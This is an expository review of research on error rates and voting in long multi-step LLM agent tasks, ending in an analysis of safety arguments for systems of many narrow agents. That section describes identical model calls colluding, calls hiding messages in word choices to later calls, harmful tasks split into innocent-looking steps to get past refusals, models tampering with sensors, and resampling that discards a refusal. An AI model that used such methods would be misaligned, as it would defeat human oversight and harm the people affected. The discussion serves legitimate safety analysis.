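The 2026 paper *LEAD*, which found uniformly low error rates on Towers of Hanoi steps, also tested Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with hard steps. It starts with a row containing, from left to right, *n* red checkers, an empty cell and *n* blue checkers. The player has to swap the two colours. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes *n*(*n* + 2) moves.

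As in MAKER, each call received the current board and a strategy that leads to the shortest solution, and returned one move and the resulting board. The researchers compared three approaches: one sample per step, voting until one answer led by three votes, and a lookahead method, also called LEAD. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

| Model | *n* | Moves | One sample | Voting | Lookahead |
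|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
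| Qwen3 | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Voting failed for GPT-5.2 because the model was usually wrong on some steps, not because the solution was long. With *n* = 16, a 4% success rate without voting over 288 moves corresponds to an error rate of about 1.1% per move if errors are spread evenly. Voting should then succeed almost every time, and it succeeded 96% of the time. With *n* = 15 the solution is shorter, at 255 moves, yet voting never succeeded, because on some steps the model was wrong more than half the time. MAKER completed more than 4,000 times as many moves with a much weaker model. For GPT-5.2, voting worked on both even sizes and did badly on all three odd ones.

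In most errors, the model chose a correct move but wrote down the new board incorrectly. When a checker should have joined a long block of its own colour, o4-mini tended to leave one checker out of the block, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra one. For each of GPT-5.2's two hardest steps with *n* = 13, at least 98 of 100 samples gave one of two boards, so the wrong votes had little chance to split, unlike those at MAKER's step 10,241.

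Splitting the step in two would not have solved the problem. When o4-mini only had to update the board for a given move, 32 votes worked hardly better than they did on the full step. The researchers suggest, but did not test, numbering the checkers or the cells, because copying errors were less of a problem in the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number.

An even simpler remedy was to have a program check the length of the board, which changes when a checker is missing or extra. MAKER's red-flagging discarded any position that did not contain every disk exactly once, but the voting baseline in *LEAD* had no such filter. The experiment therefore shows that voting alone fails on hard steps, but it does not show that MAKER with a similar filter would have failed on this puzzle.

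### How lookahead recovers a hard step

Strict decomposition gives each call only the current position. This keeps irrelevant text out of the prompt, but it also means that every sample meets the hard step in the same form. Lookahead makes some calls approach the step from further back. It works as follows:

1. The model predicts the next move and board in several separate samples, usually *n* of them. If all agree, the agent accepts the answer.
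2. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves in a row, called a rollout, starting from the current position. It writes another rollout starting from the position one move earlier.
3. Software discards a rollout that contradicts the move already accepted, and has the model try again.
4. Each remaining rollout casts a vote for the undecided step, and the process repeats until one answer leads by three.

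On GPT-5.2's hardest step with *n* = 15, rollouts that began on the step got it right 50% of the time, those that began one move earlier 74% of the time, and those that began two moves earlier every time. In the rollouts that began one move earlier, accuracy stayed at 74% after the first move, so the 26% that failed had apparently gone wrong on that move. If the agent has already accepted the correct first move, the filter removes those failures. Each round then adds one vote that is almost always right and one that is right half the time, so the right answer will almost never trail in the vote.

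Lookahead thus restores some of the context that decomposition removes. The call has to keep track of a short stretch of the solution, and a correct start makes the following moves more reliable. Lookahead uses more tokens, however, and slightly lowers o4-mini's accuracy on easy steps. With Qwen3 and *n* = 14, it did worse than voting.

Removing any one of three parts of the method lowered the success rate. For o4-mini with *n* = 13, success fell from 76% to 52% without the filter, to 28% without looking past the current step, and to 0% without combining rollouts from different starting points. For GPT-5.2 with *n* = 15, it fell from 100% to 80% without the filter, to 32% without looking ahead, and to 60% without combining rollouts.

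The agent looks ahead only when its samples disagree. If 90% of samples give the same wrong board, 17 samples will all agree on it about 17% of the time, and the agent will accept it. The researchers expected such agreement to bring the success rate close to zero for GPT-5.2 with *n* = 17 and Qwen3 with *n* = 16, so they drew 70 samples at the first stage in those two cases. With 70 samples, the chance of such agreement falls to 0.06%. The 80% and 60% success rates therefore come from a sample count adjusted for those boards, and no number of samples would expose a step that the model gets wrong the same way every time.

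### Different models, different hard steps

The three models failed on largely different steps. With *n* = 13, the distribution of errors over steps differed much more between models than between repeated samples of one model. The voting results in the table also differed between models. Qwen3 succeeded 94% of the time with *n* = 15, where GPT-5.2 always failed, and GPT-5.2 succeeded 96% of the time with *n* = 16, where Qwen3 always failed.

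A mixture of models could therefore raise accuracy back above 50% on some hard steps. If one model is right 40% of the time on a step and another 90%, then on average 65% of the samples are right in a pool drawn equally from both. The researchers suggest such mixtures but did not test them. The puzzle may also be unusually favourable to mixtures, because models often make the same mistakes on questions that depend on outside knowledge.

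### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A step can also become harder because of what the agent did before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of many common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

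The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context reduces accuracy even without errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

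Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors, because until the first error the history contains none to imitate. It matters for agents that are supposed to notice a mistake and recover, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failed runs on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which steps were wrong.

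Decomposition largely prevents self-conditioning, because a model cannot imitate earlier errors that are not in its prompt. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt let Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, work correctly for longer. Voting over samples helped it only slightly when the samples used about as many tokens in total as a written chain of reasoning would. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because rechecking introduced new errors.

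But decomposition does not correct errors in the state that one call passes to the next. If a fresh call receives a wrong total, it can add the next number correctly and still return a wrong total.

### Errors that build up within a response

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation for why long responses fail. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens by their relevance to the next one. The paper assumes that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up over the context, and that the transformer produces a wrong token once the total error exceeds a limit.

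The total error can point in *q* directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The model treats its size in each direction as a normally distributed random number whose spread grows in proportion to the task's length *c*. In the simplest case, *q* = 2, the chance of a fully correct response is

1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* measures the noise. The table compares this with the product rule when both give 50% at a length of 100.

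| Length | Accumulation model, *q* = 2 | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 100% | 93% |
| 50 | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 16% | 25% |
| 400 | 4% | 6% |

The product rule and the accumulation of noise predict different effects of decomposition. Under the product rule, splitting the 100 steps between two calls leaves the chance of success at 50%. If noise accumulates and each call starts afresh, two calls of 50 steps succeed 88% of the time (0.94²), without any voting. In that case, the text passed between the calls performs the restoration, because writing down a definite token discards the noise behind it, provided the token is right.

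Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. One task was a version of the Towers of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks. The models were given the algorithm but still failed on long sequences much as the formula predicts. On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked again when the prompt told the model to use a particular algorithm, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

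The good fits support the shape of the curve more than the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and because a version in which the errors add up independently, so that their spread grows more slowly, fits about as well. The success of a remedy suggested by the theory is better evidence for the mechanism. When prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that each digit was labeled with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

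That remedy resembles the proposal to number the checkers. Decomposition reduces Checkers Jumping to one move per call, but each call still has to copy a board of up to 35 cells that contains long runs of identical symbols. Such copying is error-prone, so noise can still build up within the input and output of a single step, even though decomposition stops it from building up across steps.

### Whether stronger models remove hard steps

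Stronger models remove some of these problems. In the running-total experiment, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when given a correct history. Larger models still showed self-conditioning, but reasoning eliminated it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. When Sinha and colleagues put many additions into a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, while the leading models that answered without reasoning handled no more than six.

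Hard steps are more likely to persist as models improve. From o4-mini to GPT-5.2, the largest board that voting could usually complete grew from *n* = 11 to *n* = 16, but GPT-5.2 still failed on smaller boards in between. On this puzzle, the stronger model had fewer hard steps in some places and new ones in others. This evidence covers only one puzzle and three models, all older than GPT-6 Astra. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on arithmetic chains, its errors were still concentrated on particular numbers, though repeated attempts usually succeeded.

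Making hard steps rarer helps less than it seems to, because the product rule applies to them too. If a fraction *h* of steps is hard, scattered at random, a run of *n* steps avoids all of them with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Voting can make the other errors negligible, but *h* then acts as the error rate per step. A model with one hard step in 100,000 would meet about ten in a million-step run. To have a 95% chance of meeting none, it could have at most about five in 100 million, which is also the limit on the error rate per step for an agent with no error correction.

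## Whether a task can be cut into small checkable steps

Describing a task as a series of steps, even hard ones, assumes that somebody has already identified them. Von Neumann's builder starts from a finished circuit diagram, but an agent that has to find out why a company's sales fell must first work out the steps itself.

### Finding a plan and carrying it out

Meyerson and colleagues tested execution and supplied the insight themselves by putting the strategy in every prompt. This made little difference for the Towers of Hanoi, because models most often propose that strategy on their own. The researchers expect insight to be harder to protect on other tasks, because it is more open-ended and some of its uncertainty may be irreducible.

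Meyerson and colleagues consider it a central question whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too many resources to find. A decomposition always exists in a trivial sense, because a model's own computation consists of simple operations on a chip, such as multiplications, but nobody could judge from a single multiplication whether the agent is solving the right problem. A useful decomposition has steps that people or models can describe in language and that need little context. Meyerson and colleagues hope that most tasks have one, but their experiment does not show this.

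They suggest treating the division of a task as another step to vote on, as in their multiplication trial. However, a task can have several good plans, which can split the vote and let a bad plan win. Suppose that 70% of sampled plans are sound but divide evenly among five approaches, while the other 30% all make the same mistake. Each sound approach then gets 14% of the votes, and the wrong plan wins with 30%. A judge could prevent this by counting all the sound plans together, but only if it can recognise a sound plan.

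### Errors that no vote on the steps removes

A run can fail even if the answer to every step is right, for example because the planned steps don't lead to the goal. If an agent's plan is sound 90% of the time and nothing reveals a bad plan along the way, the agent can succeed at most 90% of the time, however many votes each step gets.

Another cause is a wrong specification, meaning that the description of a step doesn't match what the user needs. Meyerson and Qiu analyse a program with *k* functions and *b* bugs. An agent that rewrites the whole program for every bug, rereading all the earlier versions each time, does roughly *bk*² times as much work as an agent that sees only the faulty function. With 100 functions and 10 bugs, that is 100,000 times as much work. But the analysis assumes that every function comes with a short, precise and correct description. If a description wrongly treats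 prices as including tax, code with the same mistake will pass the votes and tests based on that description.

The specification also determines what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave the small open model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the longest text, 6% of its 200 responses had the wrong number, and 25.5% lacked the required answer line. The error rate was 6% for a reader who needed only the number and 29.5% for a program that also needed that line.

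A step can also lack information that it needed. If two situations require different answers but produce the same prompt, no call can be reliably right in both. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this in general form. Let *C* be the full context, *M* a message that an agent writes from it, and Pₑ the lowest error rate that any method could achieve with the given information. Then

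Pₑ(*C*) ≤ Pₑ(*M*)

because anyone who has *C* can write *M* and then proceed in the same way. The limit applies equally to a thousand votes among calls that see only *M*. Microagents therefore need a designer who knows in advance which facts each step will require.

### A ledger and a study

Two tasks show how far the theorems' terms apply to an agent's work. One is reconciling a ledger with a bank statement, and the other is designing a study of whether a new reading programme helps schoolchildren.

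| Notion | Reconciling a ledger | Designing a study |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One transaction | No fixed list, because a later choice can reopen an earlier one |
| What the next step needs | The balance and any open items | Potentially every earlier decision and the reasons for it |
| Same answer | The same amount | Undefined for whole designs, since two can differ throughout and both be sound |
| Check | Recalculate and compare with the statement | Expert judgment, because a flawed study also produces a result |
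| Component error rate | The share of wrong entries | Undefined where experts disagree about the right choice |

Some parts of the study resemble the ledger. Once the researchers have decided how small an effect they want to detect and how much risk of error they accept, a formula gives the number of pupils they need. An agent can repeat that calculation and take the majority answer, and a program can check it. "Same answer" has no clear definition when the agent is choosing what to measure, because a reading test and a teacher's rating can both be reasonable. Checking whether the comparison group is fair is unreliable, because the data don't show differences that nobody measured.

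The choices also depend on each other more than Simon's subassemblies do. A more precise reading test may need fewer pupils but cost more per pupil, which changes how many schools can take part. Even the ledger task partly resembles the study, because someone has to decide what to do about a payment that appears on neither list.

### Findings lost between agents

Many agent systems divide a large task into a tree. A top agent briefs subagents, which investigate and send back summaries. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) calculates how many of the subagents' findings reach the top agent. In von Neumann's circuits, several copies compute the same bit, so the others can outvote a faulty one. Subagents work on different parts of a task, so if one drops a finding, no other subagent has a copy to replace it.

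Suppose that an agent with *b* items in front of it keeps each one with probability *Cb*^(−δ). *C* is the chance of keeping a single item, and δ measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. An agent that reads all *N* findings itself keeps *CN*^(1−δ) of them on average. In a tree with *k* levels, each agent reads *b* = *N*^(1/*k*) items and a finding has to survive *k* summaries, so the expected number that arrives is

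*N* × (*Cb*^(−δ))ᵏ = *C*ᵏ*N*^(1−δ)

Smaller contexts reduce the crowding at each level, but findings pass through more levels. These two effects cancel exactly, leaving an extra factor of *C* for every level.

Rong He estimated these numbers partly from 600 records of a deep-research agent, which searches the web to answer questions. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn referred to it 57% of the time. The crowding exponent δ was about 0.34. The estimate of the loss from briefings comes from 1,012 multi-agent runs whose failures other researchers had labelled. About one brief in sixteen went off target. An additional level therefore keeps about 54% of the findings (0.571 × 0.939).

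Depth also helps because a subagent's context disappears when it finishes, while an error in the top agent's context stays for the rest of the run. The table assumes 1,000 findings and a 1% chance that each item the top agent reads is wrong.

| Levels | Findings kept, relative to one level | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 54% | 32 | 73% |
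| 3 | 29% | 10 | 90% |

Weighing the two effects, Rong He finds that two or three levels are best for typical tasks.

The last column is based on the generous assumption that a summary of many findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If subagents are as likely to pass on wrong findings as right ones, depth removes errors only by discarding right and wrong findings alike. Depth protects against errors only if subagents catch them, and subagents that do this are verifiers with their own error rates.

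The measurements are also rough. Rong He acknowledges that the 57% counts as losses even results the agent had no use for, and that it describes a search result entering the agent's next turn, not a subagent's report moving up a tree. All 600 records come from one agent design. The briefing estimate relies almost entirely on one framework and treats an off-target brief as a total loss, although the subagent usually still returns something useful.

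A third dataset covers 743,819 tool calls by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Only 7.8% of the sessions that used tools started a subagent, usually early, and a fuller context did not make this more likely. When these agents divide a task, they therefore tend to do so before they have learned much about it.

### When splitting beats a single agent

The tree model counts findings, but long contexts also make each step less reliable. Anchan and Sen weigh this against the information lost in handoffs. They measure losses on a logarithmic scale, on which a loss of *h* multiplies the chance of success by e^(−*h*). Suppose that each step adds enough text to raise the loss on every later step by *a*, and that each handoff to a fresh agent costs *h*. If an agent hands over after *m* steps, the avoidable loss per step is roughly

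*am*/2 + *h*/*m*

which is smallest at *m* = √(2*h*/*a*). This is the Young–Daly rule with handoffs in place of checkpoints. In their example *a* is 0.002 and *h* is 0.02, so each agent should handle four or five steps. If *a* is zero, every handoff is a pure loss and a single agent is best at any length.

Anchan and Sen used gpt-oss-20b to test the model on artificial ledgers. Some entries cancelled an earlier transaction identified only by number, so the agent had to know the original amount. One system kept the whole history in a single conversation. The other started a fresh agent after every five transactions and gave it a short note with the balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions. The agent with the full history had an error rate per step that rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000.

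The researchers used this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff loss to predict how often each system would succeed. They left out percentage fees, which are usually wrong when the balance before them is wrong.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
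| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting the task did better at every length tested, but without votes or checks it still failed on most of the longer ledgers. The break-even point predicted by the model was ten transactions, and the researchers did not test ledgers that short. They chose their method of analysis after the runs had finished, and their estimate of the handoff loss, 0.036, is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero.

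A loss of 0.036 per handoff would halve the chance of success over 20 handoffs. A million-step run with a fresh call at each step can tolerate a loss of only about 5 in 100 million per handoff, even if every vote is right. MAKER met this limit by passing on the complete position of the disks. A research project has no comparably short and complete description of its state.

### Evidence beyond puzzles

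Multi-agent systems often use more computation than the single agents they are compared with. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore proposes comparing them with the best single agent that uses the same total computation. Tran and Kiela came close to this standard by giving both kinds of system the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every token budget except the smallest, which left almost no room for reasoning. Their theory allows for multi-agent systems to do better when a model uses a long or noisy context badly.

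*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six multi-agent designs and a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1. The single agent got 76.7% right. One multi-agent design got 79.7% right but used 27% more tokens, and the other five did worse than the single agent. In one design, agents with different roles discuss an answer. On the 371 mathematics problems where its first and final answers could be compared, the discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only six.

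Jarvis, a design that plans a task and assigns the parts to separate executors, was among those five. But on GAIA, whose tasks require web searches, files and tools, it solved 46.7% of 165 tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This was a single run, but it suggests that planning and dividing a task can help on work similar to what people give to agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison, tested 260 combinations of model, task and design with matched computation. Dividing work among agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a planning game in which each action limits the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single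 agent. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams whose coordinator checked the results. This supports checking the results when a task is divided, although the study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

Results also depend on who divides the task. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues on investors' transactions buried in long price tables. Experts gave each investor separate agents for finding and calculating figures, and ordinary software coordinated them. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the cost rose 16%. Six automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost. The older GPT-4o gained only half a point from the experts' division because it could not carry out the steps.

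Unlike MAKER, none of these experiments voted on every small step. They show that decomposition can help with ordinary work, but not that it can make that work as reliable as MAKER's.

### Tasks that tolerate errors

Many tasks may not need that level. Rong He's protection formula counts a task as failed if a single item is wrong. At Claude Code's 4.6% error rate for tool calls, the formula implies that nearly every session should use subagents. Rong He concludes that it is probably too strict, because one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't ruin the result. Failed tool calls are also visible, so an agent can try again.

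Tolerance for errors varies within a task as well as between tasks. In the reading study, the researchers can correct a misprinted question after a trial with a few pupils, but if they compare volunteers with pupils who refused to take part, they cannot repair the comparison once the programme has ended. If every sentence of the design had to be free of errors, the researchers would spend most of their effort on mistakes that matter little.

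Splitting a task into steps can also make errors harder to repair. When Anchan and Sen's fresh agents calculated late fees from a wrong balance, 283 of 340 fees were wrong, compared with 3 of 55 when the balance was right. The agents could not recalculate the balance because they had only a short note, not the full history. An agent that sees the whole task may notice that its results no longer make sense and revise the plan, but an agent that sees only one step has nothing to compare its result with.

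## Safety arguments for systems of many narrow agents

Some researchers consider systems of narrow agents safer than a single powerful model because an agent that sees only one step of a task cannot easily pursue a large goal of its own. Meyerson and colleagues make this argument in the closing discussion of their MAKER paper, provided that people can split important real-world problems into small steps. However, an agent that sees only one step also cannot notice that the task as a whole has gone wrong.

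### The argument for microagents

The argument has four premises:

1. Each step has a clear and limited purpose, so a designer can strictly limit what a call sees and what it can affect.
2. Several calls work on each step independently, which makes it harder for them to collude on a harmful action.
3. Small models can do most of the work, and they lack some harmful behaviours that can arise in more powerful models.
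4. People or programs can audit each step. Cognizant adds that every microagent's output is easy to interpret.

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that systems of many narrow agents could bring the benefits of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) with much less risk than building ever larger single models. They also suggest that small models with narrow tasks are less likely to become sentient and suffer.

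The MAKER run supports only the claim that small models can do the work. Each call could only return a move and a position of the disks, so the model had no reason or opportunity to do harm.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, considered how to build a capable system out of many weaker agents. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of acting against their users, and any one of them can spoil the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. Christiano called the task of lowering this risk "reliability amplification."

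He proposed drawing three agents at random, letting them discuss the decision and having each suggest an action. Each agent then approves any suggestions it considers acceptable, and the system picks at random among the suggestions with the most approvals. Two or more of the three agents are bad only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good suggestion. If they can't, the choice is effectively random and the system fails 1% of the time, as often as a single agent.

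Christiano was concerned with agents' intentions, whereas MAKER corrects accidental errors. He saw three difficulties that ordinary redundant computation does not have. First, a decision can have many good answers. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good agents cannot agree on an answer, voting cannot push the error rate below 1%. Second, the agents need similar abilities, because a much cleverer bad agent could mislead the others. Third, discussion takes time away from working on the problem.

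His calculation assumes that the three agents go bad independently. If a model acquired a bad aim in training, every copy has the same aim, and a vote among three copies fails 1% of the time instead of 0.03%. MAKER's repeated sampling therefore does not protect against a model that is bad throughout. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published the broader objection that no concrete setup seems to make all parts of Christiano's scheme work at once.

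*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, defines the term as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In one test of the idea on people, Ought (2020) wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review or the other steps. Participants who judged the main claim alone did no better than chance. When different participants judged the steps beneath it, their combined verdicts were better than chance, because some of them spotted implausible steps in arguments for false claims. This is direct evidence that people with very little context can jointly detect a bad argument, but the method worked only for some arguments, and Ought calls its analysis exploratory.

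In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought distinguished systems that people supervise step by step from systems that people train only on final results. They argued that a capable model trained only on final results may learn to make them look good by any means, including tampering with the sensors that measure them. A system may avoid this if every component has a role that people understand and is rewarded in training only for that role.

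Dividing a system into parts isn't enough for this purpose. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a component that appears to model the game, but training adjusts all the components together to win, so that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to train components together, because this almost always improves the measured result.

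*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes dividing the work of AI among "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of task-focused systems that together can do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. In an engineering service, for example, one component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. No component has the task of improving itself or shaping the world at large. Drexler expects developers to select against components that do anything beyond their assigned tasks, since this would waste resources.

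Meyerson and colleagues rely on small models, but Drexler's components can be superintelligent and have extensive knowledge, as long as their tasks are bounded. A translation system benefits from knowledge of chemistry, sport and history, but its only task is to turn one text into another.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Giving each agent a narrow task limits what it can do alone, but not what many agents can do together. Suppose one agent removes the names from a medical database, and three others publish the patients' postcodes, birth dates and sex, one column each. Each column is harmless alone, but together they identify most patients. In the United States, about 40,000 postcodes, 29,000 possible birth dates over 80 years and two sexes give more than two billion combinations for some 340 million people.

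*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can combine several language models to do harm that no single model would do alone, even if each is safe by the usual tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a real case, an espionage campaign in which the attackers got help from its Claude model partly by presenting small tasks that looked innocent out of context.

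Better checks on single steps cannot solve this. If a legitimate project and a harmful one both produce the same prompt, a reviewer who sees only that prompt has to allow both or refuse both. Tran and Kiela's result about lost context applies to reviewers as well as agents. Splitting a task into narrow steps also removes a safeguard, because a model that sees the whole task can refuse to take part.

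A designer can respond by adding a monitor that sees the whole task but can only stop it. Most calls remain narrow, and a false alarm causes only delay. However, the monitor has to understand how the steps fit together, so it may need to be a person or a powerful model.

Even a single call can do great harm if its output triggers an action with large consequences. A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" has a very narrow task, but its answer might release a payment or shut down a power station. The software that acts on the answer determines how much influence the call has.

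### Separate calls and collusion

Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile, and he lists five conditions that disrupt it. MAKER meets only some of them.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | In MAKER |
|---|---|
| Many participants have to take part | Three matching votes can decide a step |
| One participant who refuses can spoil the plan | The others can outvote it |
| Participants differ in their histories and aims | All are calls to the same model |
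| Each makes a single decision that most others can't observe | Yes, because a call has no memory and sees only the previous move and the current position |
| Participants don't share knowledge of their situation | Partly, because each call knows the rules and the strategy but not the other calls' answers |

Identical calls to a model can act together without communicating. If something in the prompt leads one to give a harmful answer, it will probably lead the others to give the same one. Drexler considers a worst case in which very capable systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate. He replies that they would also infer that critics unlike themselves exist, and so would judge deception too risky. That reply depends on critics that a system made of one model does not have.

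Giving each reviewer a veto makes collusion harder than voting does. Suppose five reviewers each notice a harmful answer half the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them can stop the run, they catch 97% of harmful answers, compared with 50% if a majority has to object. If they all notice the same harmful answers, they catch only 50% under either rule.

Separate calls can also pass information to later ones through their answers. In the Towers of Hanoi, each step has only one right answer, so a call that hid a message in its answer would have to give a wrong one, and would normally be outvoted. Ordinary text leaves more room for hidden messages, because a call that chooses among 1,000 equally good wordings can convey about ten bits to a later call that knows the code. Fixed formats reduce this room, but they suit only some kinds of work.

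### Small models with large collective abilities

The argument that a system is safe because its small models lack dangerous abilities holds only if the system lacks those abilities too. Meyerson and colleagues' own claim of a multi-agent advantage is a reason to doubt that it does. If many calls to a small model can achieve what no single agent can, testing the small model alone doesn't reveal what the system can do. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, used decomposition to get GPT-3 to complete arithmetic tasks it otherwise could not do.

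*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) extends this concern to whole networks. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. Safety tests on individual agents would miss it. The paper proposes that such agents trade services in controlled markets, with audit records, reputations and human oversight. The recommendation to test and govern the group is sensible even if the hypothesis about how general intelligence will first appear proves wrong.

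Drexler also warns that connected services may start to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for more study of when connected services start to behave this way.

An ability that exists only in an assembled system of small models may be easier to remove than one that a single model has learned, because the designer can take away tools, cut connections or limit the number of calls. These measures don't help against someone who obtains both the models and the plan for connecting them.

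It is also uncertain how much of the work small models can do. MAKER gave the model a complete strategy in each call, and Meyerson and colleagues expect more general systems to need different models for different roles. In the experiment with investors' transactions, GPT-4o hardly benefited from the experts' division of the task because it could not carry out the steps. If small models make 99% of the calls but a powerful model does the planning, the system still contains a powerful model, in its most influential position.

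### Auditing a million steps

Short steps with a clear purpose are easier to inspect than one long response, but there are many more of them. Reading the accepted moves of the MAKER run at ten seconds each would take a person about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. An auditor who checks a random 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of finding the harmful step if there is only one, and a 63% chance of finding at least one if there are 100.

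When a task's rules are simple, as in the Towers of Hanoi, software can check every step. For other work, the auditor would probably be another model, which would make errors of its own. An auditor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million steps, and people would have to investigate them. If the auditor is the same kind of model as the agents, it may miss the same problems they do.

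Ought's experiment suggests that auditors with little context can find some faults, but its participants looked for implausible claims in short arguments. Auditing for harm is harder when every step is plausible and only the combination is dangerous. It also depends on each step meaning what it appears to mean, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this to stop being true if developers train the components together.

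A full record of steps still helps after something has gone wrong, because an investigator can find the first step where the system departed from its plan, replay that call and see exactly what information the agent had. A single model's internal computation leaves no comparable record that people can easily read.

### Who writes the plan

The person or model that divides a task decides what the steps add up to, and so has the power that the microagents lack. If a model plans a task that people don't fully understand, that model needs a broad view of the task and influences every step. None of the four premises applies to it.

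Drexler expects people to keep control of important plans, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategic decisions usually leave time for a person to choose. He also recommends using several different systems to propose plans and others to criticise them. Plans can be much easier to review than their execution. For example, two sentences describe the strategy that produced more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi. But someone reviewing a plan for a company or an army may understand every sentence and still overlook the plan's consequences.

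Reliable execution also does not make a bad goal safe. Error correction removes deviations from the plan, including an agent's refusal to carry out a harmful step. MAKER's format filter would discard a refusal, and the system would take another sample. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected number of calls is inversely proportional to the share of responses that pass this filter. If a model refused a step 90% of the time and otherwise answered in the right format, the system would need ten times as many calls on average for that step, but it would continue. Designers can avoid this by having the system stop and alert a person whenever a model refuses.

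The people who choose the goal may also have bad intentions or be mistaken. Drexler warns that AI services could empower criminals, and that even systems that give people what they think they want can do great harm. He compares such systems to news that spreads whether or not it is true. A lower component error rate makes a system better at doing what its owners ask, even when that is harmful.

### Evidence and possible tests

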